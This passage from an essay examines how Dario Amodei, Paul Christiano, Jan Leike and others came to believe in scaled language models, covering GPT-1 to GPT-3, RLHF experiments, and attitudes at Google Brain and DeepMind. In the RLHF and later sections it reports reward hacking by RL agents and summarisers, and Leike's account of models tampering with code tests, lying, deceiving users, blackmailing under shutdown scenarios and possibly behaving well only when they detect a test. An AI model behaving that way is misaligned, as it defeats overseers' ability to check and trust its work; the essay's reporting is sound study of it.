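GPT-1 convinced Amodei that this argument was right. Alec Radford of OpenAI had pretrained it on text and then fine-tuned it for a range of other tasks. His results suggested that, unlike a better speech recogniser, which is only better at speech, a better language model would be better at many things after a little extra training. Amodei described this to Patel as "halfway to everywhere". There was also a lot of room to scale up, since researchers were training such models on between one and eight GPUs, and trillions of words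 of text were available.

Access partly explains this step, because Amodei was looking at a colleague's result. He told Fridman that he first saw the GPT-1 results in 2017. If he is right, he saw them at least five months before June 2018, when they were published and anyone could read about the fine-tuning.

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on literary text, and it was poor at predicting other kinds of writing. Amodei says the models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broader collection of web pages. He remembers giving GPT-2 a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

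In *Improving AI*, Amodei describes giving GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a sixth sentence in English. The model's French was so bad that looking up each word in a dictionary might have been better. Some people concluded that OpenAI had built a bad translator, but Amodei was impressed that a model trained to predict web text could pick up the task from five examples at all, and he saw no reason for the improvement to stop there.

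This comparison comes close to separating access from experience, because both groups were judging the same published ability. The sceptics were right about how good it was, but Amodei cared more about how it would change with scale. He had seen a speech recogniser go from 29 errors per hundred words to 8.5 when only the amount of data changed, and that very likely affected how he read a terrible translation. However, he could also experiment with the full model, which most readers couldn't do.

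### What experiments teach that a paper may not

GPT-3 surprised Amodei by writing simple Python programs when the usual view was that language models couldn't reason. Much of what it wrote was simple enough to memorise, but it could also handle new situations and write code that didn't exist anywhere on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work.

He was convinced that the model's programming would improve because OpenAI had done no special work on it. The team found that between 0.1% and 1% of the text it had scraped from the web was Python. A lab could therefore use a larger model, collect far more code and clean it up, all without a new idea. The same programs would have been much less promising if OpenAI had spent two years assembling the best possible collection of Python to get them, though they would have looked identical to someone reading about them.

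But an employee could explain this in a sentence to a colleague who had never trained a network, so it counts more as lab access than as hands-on experience. Other lessons are harder to pass on.

One thing researchers can learn from training models is that disappointing results may come from a fault in the training setup. Hestness and colleagues found that their word models began to fall short of the expected curve when trained on 10% of a large text collection. This prompted them to check their training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. (The batch is the number of examples the network processes between adjustments, and the learning rate controls how big each adjustment is.) Amodei similarly told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off until researchers fixed a numerical problem.

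People with this experience should react less to a plateau. Suppose two people each give the scaling hypothesis odds of 1:1, and then a larger model barely improves on a smaller one. The first thinks this result is 90% likely if the hypothesis is false and 30% likely if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the odds fall to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The second has seen many networks stall because of bad settings, and also thinks the result is 90% likely if the hypothesis is false, but 60% likely if it is true. The ratio is 2/3, so the odds fall only to 2:3, or 40%.

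The apparent plateau on LAMBADA in early 2020 was one such case. But someone in the habit of discounting plateaus could also stick with a method that really had stopped working, since there is always another setting to try.

Experimenters can also try many small variations, and at Baidu they could do it quickly. Training one of the larger speech networks would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but the team used 8 or 16 and finished in three to five days. They could therefore find out within a week whether more data or more layers would help. Papers usually leave out most of these variations. Amodei and colleagues give a sentence or two to each of two other ways of adding batch normalisation that didn't work.

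A trend that appears in several fields is also easier to recognise in one's own experiments than in the literature. The Baidu speech team reported a power law in 2015, and in 2017 a group working on images reported that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues cited both but thought the field hadn't yet concluded that the same form of curve should hold across most of deep learning. Until their paper came out in December 2017, a reader would have had to notice that papers using different formulas might be describing the same trend.

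A model can make progress on a task before its test scores show it. Amodei told Patel that while a model still fails at addition, the probability it gives to the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then one in 1,000. A test that marks answers right or wrong gives a score near zero at all three stages. He doesn't say when he first saw this, so it may not have contributed to his early belief.

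### Beginner's luck and the right task

Amodei calls his experience at Baidu "beginner's luck" and gives much of the credit to the task. The laboratory wanted the best speech recogniser it could get and supplied plenty of data and GPUs, so scaling up was an obvious thing to try. He contrasts this with the work of a postdoctoral researcher, who has to build a reputation by inventing something clever and new. A postdoc might train hundreds of networks and learn mainly which inventions help at a small scale.

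Robotics researchers also had plenty of hands-on experience, but they were short of data, and Amodei thinks this led some of them to conclude that scaling didn't work. So the useful experience came from a field where a laboratory could increase data, network size and training together, and where researchers were willing to use a boring method if it worked best.

Patel asked Amodei why he had extrapolated from speech to general intelligence when others hadn't, and Amodei said he didn't know. He thought most people were focused on the problem in front of them, and that his own obsession with scaling might have been random.

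### What his Baidu colleagues concluded

His colleagues are a natural comparison because they had similar tools and saw similar curves. Sharan Narang and Diamos worked on both the 2015 speech paper and the much larger study by Hestness and colleagues, which used about 50 years of GPU time. The exponents below, from that larger study, show how quickly errors or loss fall as the data grows. The last two columns are calculated from them.

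| Domain | Exponent | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% lower | 225 times |
| Word-level language models | −0.066 | 14% lower | 36,000 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figure for language models measures loss and the others measure error rates. Even so, anyone choosing a field by these slopes would have chosen images or speech. Hestness and colleagues remarked that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. Amodei chose language despite its having the shallowest slope, because text was plentiful and a modest improvement in prediction could improve performance on many other tasks, which the table doesn't show.

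Hestness and colleagues drew practical lessons about engineering and didn't discuss general intelligence. They suggested that researchers use the curves to find faults in training, set accuracy targets and decide whether to collect more data, and that chip designers use them to estimate how much computing power their customers would need. They also expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, caused by things such as mislabelled examples.

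Diamos saw more in it, at least in retrospect. He told Kantrowitz that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life". His public statements at the time were more modest. In a 2016 interview with HPCwire, he credited large data sets and deep learning with fast progress on many hard problems, such as vision and speech. According to its summary, his 2019 talk *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* would explain why deep learning scales predictably and how to apply it to important open problems.

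Technical papers rarely speculate about general intelligence, so its absence from these papers is weak evidence of what the researchers believed. The only forecast Amodei and his colleagues drew from their power law was that speech systems would keep improving with more labelled data. Judging by the papers alone, Amodei's view of scaling in 2015 was no broader than his colleagues' in 2017, and arguably narrower.

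Several people at Baidu saw the curves first-hand, but only some of them moved towards language models as a route to general AI. Amodei already wanted to study intelligence before he joined, he heard Sutskever's interpretation early, and he went on to a laboratory that was trying many kinds of task at once. Any of these could explain why he moved in that direction, though his earlier interest in intelligence had nothing to do with training models.

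### What he got wrong in 2020

Experience didn't make Amodei a reliable forecaster of what scaling would do. He told Patel that GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models seemed to have grasped the essence of language when he first looked at them. He still expected larger models to be better, but he wondered whether it would be more efficient to stop putting most of the compute into pretraining and give a model of about that size as much reinforcement learning (RL) as pretraining.

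By 2023 he considered this a mistake. Pretraining had kept producing large gains, and he thought he had underestimated how much the models were learning by themselves. He had led the GPT-3 project and watched the model's abilities appear, so hardly anyone had been in a better position to judge it. His practical knowledge had helped him see that a model that translated badly could learn to translate well, but not how much it would still have to learn after that.

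Adding RL did later prove useful. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was training models with RL after pretraining and seeing the same kind of steady gains across a wide variety of tasks. His error in 2020 was mainly about timing, since he thought the simplest method was closer to its useful limit than it was. Sceptics of language models were making the same error to a much greater degree.

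## Paul Christiano and Jan Leike: two theorists who joined labs

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike had no practical experience comparable to Amodei's work on a speech recogniser. Both trained as theorists and wrote mathematical papers with MIRI researchers before they took up deep learning. In June 2017 they published an experiment together, with Amodei as a co-author. Christiano then moved to language models about two years before Leike, although they had similar training and had used the same method. The most obvious difference between them in those two years was where they worked.

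| | Christiano | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Learning theory, Berkeley | Theory of reinforcement learning, Australian National University |
| Turn towards deep learning | By November 2016 | Around 2016 |
| First experiment with human feedback | June 2017 | June 2017 (the same paper) |
| Laboratory | OpenAI, 2017 to early 2021 | DeepMind for about four years, then OpenAI from January 2021 |
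| First published work on large language models | 2019 | 2021 |

### Christiano's case for working on known techniques

*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) describes Christiano as a recent graduate of Berkeley's theory group. He was in touch with people at the labs before he worked at one. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) with Amodei, who was then at Google Brain, and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper sets out practical research problems, such as how to train a system when people can check only a small part of what it does, using a cleaning robot as its running example.

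So Christiano knew experienced practitioners, and they may well have influenced his view of deep learning. But they couldn't have shown him GPT-1, because even Amodei recalls first seeing its results in 2017.

In an essay on prosaic AI alignment published on 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that researchers might build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought they could already write code that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but that nobody could yet write code for an alignment method that would keep such a system under control. If prosaic AI arrived the next day, he argued, people would have to finish a whole research programme while companies competed to use it.

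Christiano's evidence was public and fairly general. Over 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, which was enough for his argument about what to work on.

Part of the argument was that work on alignment is worth more if AI arrives soon, perhaps ten times more if it arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. Prosaic AI is also likelier in that case, since there is less time for anyone to discover something new. With some invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that general AI arrives soon. If it does, the chance that it is prosaic is 50%, and if it arrives later, 10%. The overall chance of prosaic AI is then only 18%. But counting the early cases ten times as heavily gives it a much larger share of what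 matters:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8} \approx 0.39$$

Someone could follow this reasoning, devote 39% of their effort to prosaic AI, and still think that deep learning would probably not be enough. So Christiano's change of direction is weaker evidence of early belief than it looks.

He also answered the objection that it was too early to start. An alignment method might depend on technical details that nobody knew yet, but researchers could guess the most likely version and work on that. If their guess had a one in four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

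MIRI's researchers had a deeper objection, that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every possible approach. If the problem was infeasible, he wanted to know early, since strong evidence might persuade other researchers to change course or coordinate. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclined him to think AI safety was reasonably likely to be easy. This is how a specialist in algorithms would reason, and his theoretical training seems to have helped lead him towards prosaic alignment, though MIRI's theorists drew the opposite conclusion from theirs.

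In the essay, Christiano thought that people would most likely train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning (RL), because extending other methods beyond human performance would need new ideas. He made no case for language models. He found it easy to imagine an RL system learning to play games. He worried that RL systems might run profit-seeking companies that outcompete human ones, and that their owners could only get them to pursue a number that is easy to calculate. In 2016, then, Christiano took deep learning seriously as a route to general AI, but he expected that route to go through RL. He did not yet have early access to language models or much experience of training networks, so neither can explain his position.

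### Human feedback in games and simulated robots

RL needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. Games provide a score, but most things people want don't come with one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human judgements instead, the method known as RLHF. A person watched two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system then trained using those predictions as its reward.

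The reward model gives each clip a total reward, *R*. The difference between two totals determines the predicted choice:

$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If clip A's total reward is 2 higher than clip B's, the model predicts people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match people's choices.

The team tried this on eight tasks with simulated robots and on seven Atari games, hiding the true score from the system. On most of the robot tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary RL with 700 human comparisons per task. The Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the system did better than one trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for starting to catch up with other cars before it had earned any points. The researchers also taught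 a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The method could go wrong if people stopped giving feedback. When the team trained the reward model in advance and then stopped updating it, the system sometimes learned to play Pong in long rallies, without losing or scoring points. Leike later saw a similar fault in the Atari game Hero. The agent would stand next to a spider, start to fire, and turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward anyway, so the agent did it again. If a person is still giving feedback, their next few judgements correct the reward model.

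Nothing in the paper depended on secret results. The games and the basic RL algorithms were available to outsiders, and other researchers had already tried simpler forms of learning from human feedback. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that he, Christiano and Amodei had each concluded independently that this was the right approach, and then began working together. So OpenAI and DeepMind brought the authors together and paid for the experiments, but probably didn't give them the idea.

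Leike also remembers thinking at the start that they would probably fail to get it working so well in the time they had. A theorist could have specified the whole method in a few lines, as the formula above nearly does. But the team had to try it to find out whether a few hundred comparisons would be enough, and the result made RLHF a practical research programme.

### Christiano's move to language

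Christiano was thinking about question-answering systems long before he had a good language model. In early 2016 he described an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to assistants, who can each call on assistants of their own. In May 2018, the month before OpenAI published GPT-1, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Their experiment had to use pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a weak image classifier, each trying to make it accept a different answer. The classifier got 59.4% right when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when it judged a debate.

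Revealing pixels stood in for arguing in ordinary language, which no model could do well enough at the time. Christiano's research plans therefore gave him a use for language models as soon as decent ones existed, whether or not he thought they would lead to general intelligence. The first decent ones happened to appear at OpenAI.

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They explained in the abstract that people often express complex information about their values in language, so learning rewards for language might be a key to making reinforcement learning safe and useful in the real world. They fine-tuned the version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters, using people's choices of the best of four pieces of text. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model's cheerful continuations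 to the original's 86% of the time.

Someone training a language model this way has to prevent it from drifting into nonsense that happens to please the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a piece of text, *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that text, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model makes a text ten times as likely as the original did, the penalty is about 2.3*β*. Training can therefore move the model towards text that people like, but only where the gain in *r* outweighs the penalty.

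Summaries were harder, and after training on 60,000 human choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. The people judging the summaries liked them, probably because a copied sentence is easy to check and rarely false. As in Hero, the models had learned an easier way to earn the reward than the one their designers intended.

In one of the team's runs, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty working, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the model began producing nothing else. An experience like this probably changes a person's view of how easily training can go wrong and how much a small amount of feedback can alter a language model.

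A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, again including Christiano, returned to summaries in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They collected about 65,000 comparisons, kept in closer touch with the people making them, and used larger models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to ones written by Reddit users 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. Optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score still made the summaries worse.

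Access explains these two papers much better than it explains the work on Atari. OpenAI released the 770-million-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019, only a month before Ziegler and colleagues published, so they must have done much of their work before outsiders could get the model. Three of the paper's eight authors, including Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-2 paper, so Christiano could learn what the models were capable of from the people who had built them.

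But lab access provided equipment as much as evidence. OpenAI released the 1.3-billion-parameter models from the 2020 paper but kept the larger ones private, and fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. An outsider might have been just as convinced that language models mattered and still had no way to do this research at that size. Comparing publication dates therefore exaggerates how much earlier insiders believed in language models. The exaggeration is smaller for the 2019 paper, since anybody could have tried the same method on the small GPT-2 that OpenAI released that February.

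Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. In *AMA* (2021), an open question session that spring, he said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to return to. He seems to have stayed interested in language models, although his choice of research alone might have suggested otherwise just as GPT-3 became famous. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on how to align future machine learning systems. Around that time, he was also debating the future pace of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He had built language models before returning to theory, and his theoretical work still took machine learning as its starting point.

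### Leike and the ideal agent

Leike became interested in general AI in 2012, while he was a master's student working on software verification, which uses mathematics to check that programs behave as intended. In a December 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, he recalls that it was unclear at the time how anyone would build general AI. He wanted to study something that would hold however it was built. This is close to MIRI's reason for studying idealised agents.

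He chose AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect RL agent, and did his doctorate with its inventor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. It discards programs that contradict those observations and weights the rest by length, halving a program's weight for each extra bit. It then uses the weighted predictions to compare every sequence of actions it could take, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, since there are infinitely many programs to run.

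Leike proved that AIXI isn't optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure program length. With researchers at MIRI, he also found a way for similar agents to predict one another. AIXI can't do this, because it assumes that its surroundings are computable, and another AIXI is not. He later thought he had focused too much on technical details that mattered for publishing papers but taught him little about real systems.

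Two public results from DeepMind changed Leike's direction. Its 2015 paper in *Nature* described DQN, a network that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Leike concluded that deep reinforcement learning was promising. He then did a brief postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined DeepMind.

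Leike had a technical reason to be sceptical of deep RL. In a small problem, an RL system can keep a table with an estimate for every situation, and mathematicians can prove that the estimates improve. A large problem has too many situations for a table, so the system has to use a formula or network that generalises from one situation to another, which theorists call function approximation. Leike pointed out that even a very simple formula can fail completely on some problems with only two situations. The little theory that existed implied that deep RL shouldn't really work, yet it was beating Go champions.

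Many clever people had already spent a long time trying to improve the theory, so he decided to use different tools. Hands-on experience can't explain that decision, because he had little of it then. He only needed to take published results more seriously than the theory he had spent years learning. Many theorists at other institutions saw AlphaGo win and continued their work as before.

### A research agenda for agents

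In November 2018, Leike and five colleagues published *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, which developed RLHF into a long-term plan. The plan depends on the idea that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. For example, Leike can't do a backflip, but he can tell from a video whether someone else has done one.

Eventually, AI systems will do work that people can't judge either. Leike's example is an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert couldn't assess the full design by looking at it, but might know that it should be fast and not overheat. In recursive reward modelling, the expert first trains one helper to estimate the chip's speed and another to report on its temperature, and uses their reports to judge the design. If the temperature report is too hard to check, the expert breaks that job down too, and so on until people can judge the remaining tasks unaided.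 Once the helpers work, researchers can train a single reward model to imitate the judgments the expert makes with their help.

Leike worried that mistakes would build up across levels. If each level is right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the final judgement, three levels are right about 86% of the time and five levels about 77%. He expected many tasks to need three to five levels. At the time of the 2019 interview, the recursive part was only an idea. Good test tasks were scarce, because they had to be too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the day.

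The method needs only outputs that people can compare, such as summaries or backflips, so it does not require an agent that acts in the world. But Leike had agents in mind. He told the Future of Life Institute that people would want systems that do more than answer questions. He said that most of what a person does with a mouse and keyboard is a sequence of decisions, which makes it a well-defined RL problem except that the reward is missing. His group was training agents to follow written instructions in simulated 3D worlds. The most exciting safety result he could imagine within five years was an agent that learned how its environment worked, learned a reward from people, and used both to plan.

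In the same interview, he said that discussion at OpenAI and at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, centred more on question answering and fine-tuning language models. By then OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, and Ziegler and colleagues had published their paper three months earlier. Leike had worked with several of the people pursuing this approach and had invented part of the method, but he still thought agents were the more important case. He was unsure even about deep RL. He said that nobody knew whether it would lead to general AI, but that safety researchers should prepare for the possibility.

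Leike's case therefore counts against any simple claim that training models leads people to believe in language models. He had two or three years of practice with deep networks and belonged to a leading lab. His experience did teach him how RLHF fails and how far it could scale, and he said he was surprised that it had worked on every problem his team had tried. But he had gained that experience from games and simulated worlds, which were his lab's main focus. As with the roboticists Amodei describes, experience in one domain was a poor guide to what would happen in another.

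### When Leike turned to language models

Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021, so if he joined because of its language models, he changed his mind during the 13 months after the interview. In that period OpenAI published its scaling laws, the GPT-3 paper and its improved work on summaries, and let some outsiders use GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, but he had probably agreed to change jobs before the training finished. So public evidence alone could have persuaded him. He may also have heard more from OpenAI privately, through former co-authors or while discussing the job.

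Leike's move to OpenAI doesn't prove that he had already settled on language models. He had other good reasons to go, since the lab was losing Christiano and several more of its safety researchers within weeks of each other. His later writing shows why he came to like language models more clearly than it shows exactly when.

In December 2022 Leike published an essay on his optimism about alignment, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* partly reproduces. He wrote that a few years earlier, the path to general AI had seemed to be training deep RL agents from scratch in many games and other environments. Such agents would learn to win or survive, but would know little about human values. In 2023 he gave Universe, a large collection of games and other computer tasks, as an example of these environments. OpenAI had released Universe in December 2016 and spent much of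 its effort on games in those years, so the expectation wasn't unique to DeepMind.

Large language models learn a great deal about people from text before anyone trains them for a particular job, whereas Leike's agents in 2019 would have had to learn what people want from thousands of comparisons. A language model can already explain what different moral theories would recommend, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change its behaviour considerably. These are reasons to think that language models are easier to align than game-playing agents. They don't show that language models will become generally intelligent, and someone who accepts them all could still expect the most capable systems to come from another approach.

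By 2022, Leike was also convinced that language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research, which he gave as one of five reasons for optimism in his essay. He had been working on language models for nearly two years by then, so it is hard to tell how much of this he believed before he started.

His work at OpenAI probably strengthened it. In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike and Christiano, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had covered a whole book. A person could judge each step without reading the book. Only about 5% of the book summaries were as good as typical human ones, but the method was very close to the recursive scheme that had lacked a suitable task in 2019. Leike's plan for agents was first put to serious use in a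 language model.

The following January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained with human feedback to do what users asked. OpenAI made them the default models in its service for programmers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. Leike told Wiblin it was wild to him how well this had worked, though he added that training a model on human preferences ought to make humans prefer it.

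So Leike, unlike Amodei, took up language models before he had worked with them himself, when the case for them was mostly public. His later experience can't explain why he first turned to them, but it can help to explain why he became so committed. By July 2023, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) records, he was leading a project with Sutskever to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years.

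### Geoffrey Irving's move in the other direction

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, also helped with the 2019 work on GPT-2. He left OpenAI for DeepMind that year. His new colleagues mostly worked on RL, but he helped build language models there, which suggests that his interest in them didn't depend only on access to OpenAI's newest results. He is the last author of the Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher, and was a senior author on Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue system that DeepMind made by training Chinchilla with human feedback.

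Irving had seen a good deal before he left OpenAI, including GPT-2 and possibly early scaling results, so access may still have been the original cause of his belief. But his case suggests that a belief formed at OpenAI could survive without continued access to inside information. Since he had trained language models himself, he could also take that practical knowledge with him.

Irving and Leike both worked at DeepMind for about a year before Leike left. Irving may have influenced him, although the public results of 2020 would have been hard to ignore anyway. Their paths also make the contrast between the labs less simple. By the end of 2020 DeepMind was training a language model larger than GPT-3, so someone who wanted to align such models could have stayed there. But OpenAI had an established team that had been applying human feedback to language models for two years.

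Christiano, Irving and Leike all worked on language models after 2020, and all had earlier worked on RL from human feedback. Christiano and Irving started working on language models first, while they were at the lab that had GPT-2. With three people, this could easily be a coincidence, but it suggests that access mattered, including access to equipment and colleagues. It gives less support to the idea that experience training any kind of neural network was enough.

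### Large-scale reinforcement learning returns

Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and now co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Soon after he left OpenAI, the laboratories brought back something he had expected in 2019 by using much more RL to improve language models at tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

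This threatened one of his reasons for optimism. A language model that has read about human values may have learned what people want, but heavy training to complete tasks could still teach it to cheat, or to resist anyone who got in its way. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that nobody could be sure beforehand that alignment would survive the increase in RL. Several early models made him nervous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. In 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic.

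Leike now thinks the memo aged badly. Anthropic tests a model by having a second model put it in difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third score its behaviour. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 behaved much better than the models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 in November did better again. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test, though he thinks this accounts for little of the improvement. He is also judging his own employer's models, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

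Early access seems to have pushed Leike towards a more pessimistic view, which he later gave up. He saw the worst versions of Opus 4, and Anthropic removed most of the deception before releasing the model to the public. Outsiders also had plenty of warning signs, but from other models.

Leike does not claim in the essay that the problem is solved. People can still read and understand most of what current models produce, and he expects many of today's methods to stop working when people no longer can. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of hard tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress. Even so, he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

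His 2019 forecast looks better after the return of RL than it did in 2022. He had expected people to want agents that could do most of what a person does at a computer, and by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. But he had been wrong about where such an agent would come from, since it learned from an enormous amount of text first and the RL came later.

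## Experienced researchers and lab insiders who were not persuaded

Leike's doubts about language models in 2019 were normal for someone in his position. Hardly anyone had more experience training neural networks or better access to unpublished results than the researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain, yet OpenAI built GPT-3 first. If either advantage had been enough to make people believe in large language models, most of these researchers would have believed early.

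### How Google Brain shared out its compute

Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and the company had far more money and computing power than OpenAI. In 2020 Gwern therefore attributed Google's failure to build something like GPT-3 to attitude, arguing that Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to spend heavily on a speculative language model. Google Brain did build some enormous networks, but Gwern thought this was mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate.

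GShard, a Google translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. It used only a small part of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. GPT-3 is dense, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. GShard's researchers had plenty of practice with huge language networks, but they trained this one on pairs of translated sentences, so it could not show whether a larger model could learn new tasks from a few examples.

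Gwern was judging from publications and from what researchers wrote on Twitter. David Luan was about the 30th person OpenAI hired, and he later led Google's work on large language models and co-led Google Brain. In the podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024), he gives another explanation, blaming the way Google Brain allocated compute. Researchers had credits to spend on the lab's chips, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to talk many colleagues into giving up their credits.

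What a lab builds is poor evidence of what its individual researchers believe, because it also depends on who controls the computing power. OpenAI put at least half of its computing power into GPT-3, a decision that a few leaders could make. If a lab instead gave 200 researchers equal compute credits, a project that needed half the compute would need 100 of them to agree. Even if 40 of them were certain that scaling would work, they couldn't run the project.

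Noam Shazeer was one of Google's believers. He co-wrote the transformer paper and GShard, and in January 2017 he and his colleagues published mixture-of-experts networks with up to 137 billion parameters. After Google developed the chatbot Meena, he circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World". According to a 2024 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, he predicted that Meena could replace the company's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Google's managers declined to release Meena. Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and three years later Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back.

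Shazeer and the managers could see the same results. He had much more practical experience than most of them, which may be why he expected so much more from the chatbot. But he had also invented a good deal of the technology, and the managers had a search business to protect.

Attitudes at Google seem to have shifted soon after GPT-3. In an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), the linguist Emily Bender recalls hearing from Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, that Gebru's colleagues kept insisting OpenAI's model was bigger and Google had to make a bigger one. Bender's account is second-hand, but it doesn't fit Gwern's picture of a company with no interest in trying.

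### Why DeepMind's founder doubted language

According to Gwern, DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms, use them to build a system as intelligent as a rat, and then reach human-level intelligence mostly by making the system larger. It expected to add language late, after solving the main problems. DeepMind also had Google's funding and didn't need to gamble. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

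Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, described his doubts to Sebastian Mallaby in the years after ChatGPT came out, and Mallaby reports them in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hassabis used to think that a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, and he didn't see how it could understand weight without ever having picked something up. An AI system of the 1990s could store the fact that a dog has legs but had no way to connect the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis expected a machine to need a robot body or a simulated world to solve it.

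He also thought human life was too varied for text to cover. Five or ten years earlier, he might have guessed that the range of possible human behaviour came to 10<sup>50</sup> bits. About fourteen trillion words from the internet turned out to capture most of it. He told Mallaby that he would have expected a system trained on that much text to be "pathetic".

Hindsight may have made this account neater, but DeepMind's original business plan, written much earlier, supports part of it. The plan described the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" as influential but mistaken.

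Gwern attributed DeepMind's slowness to the lab's doubt that scale was enough, while Hassabis attributes it to his own doubt that text was enough. Both are probably right. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues disparage OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. The reviewer thinks DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

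Hassabis now thinks that language is more grounded than he had realised. He thinks some of the grounding in chatbots comes from the people who rate their answers, since those people have experienced the physical world. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 had no training from human raters and was already good enough to unsettle experienced language researchers in 2020. It seems more important that the people who wrote its training text had also experienced the physical world.

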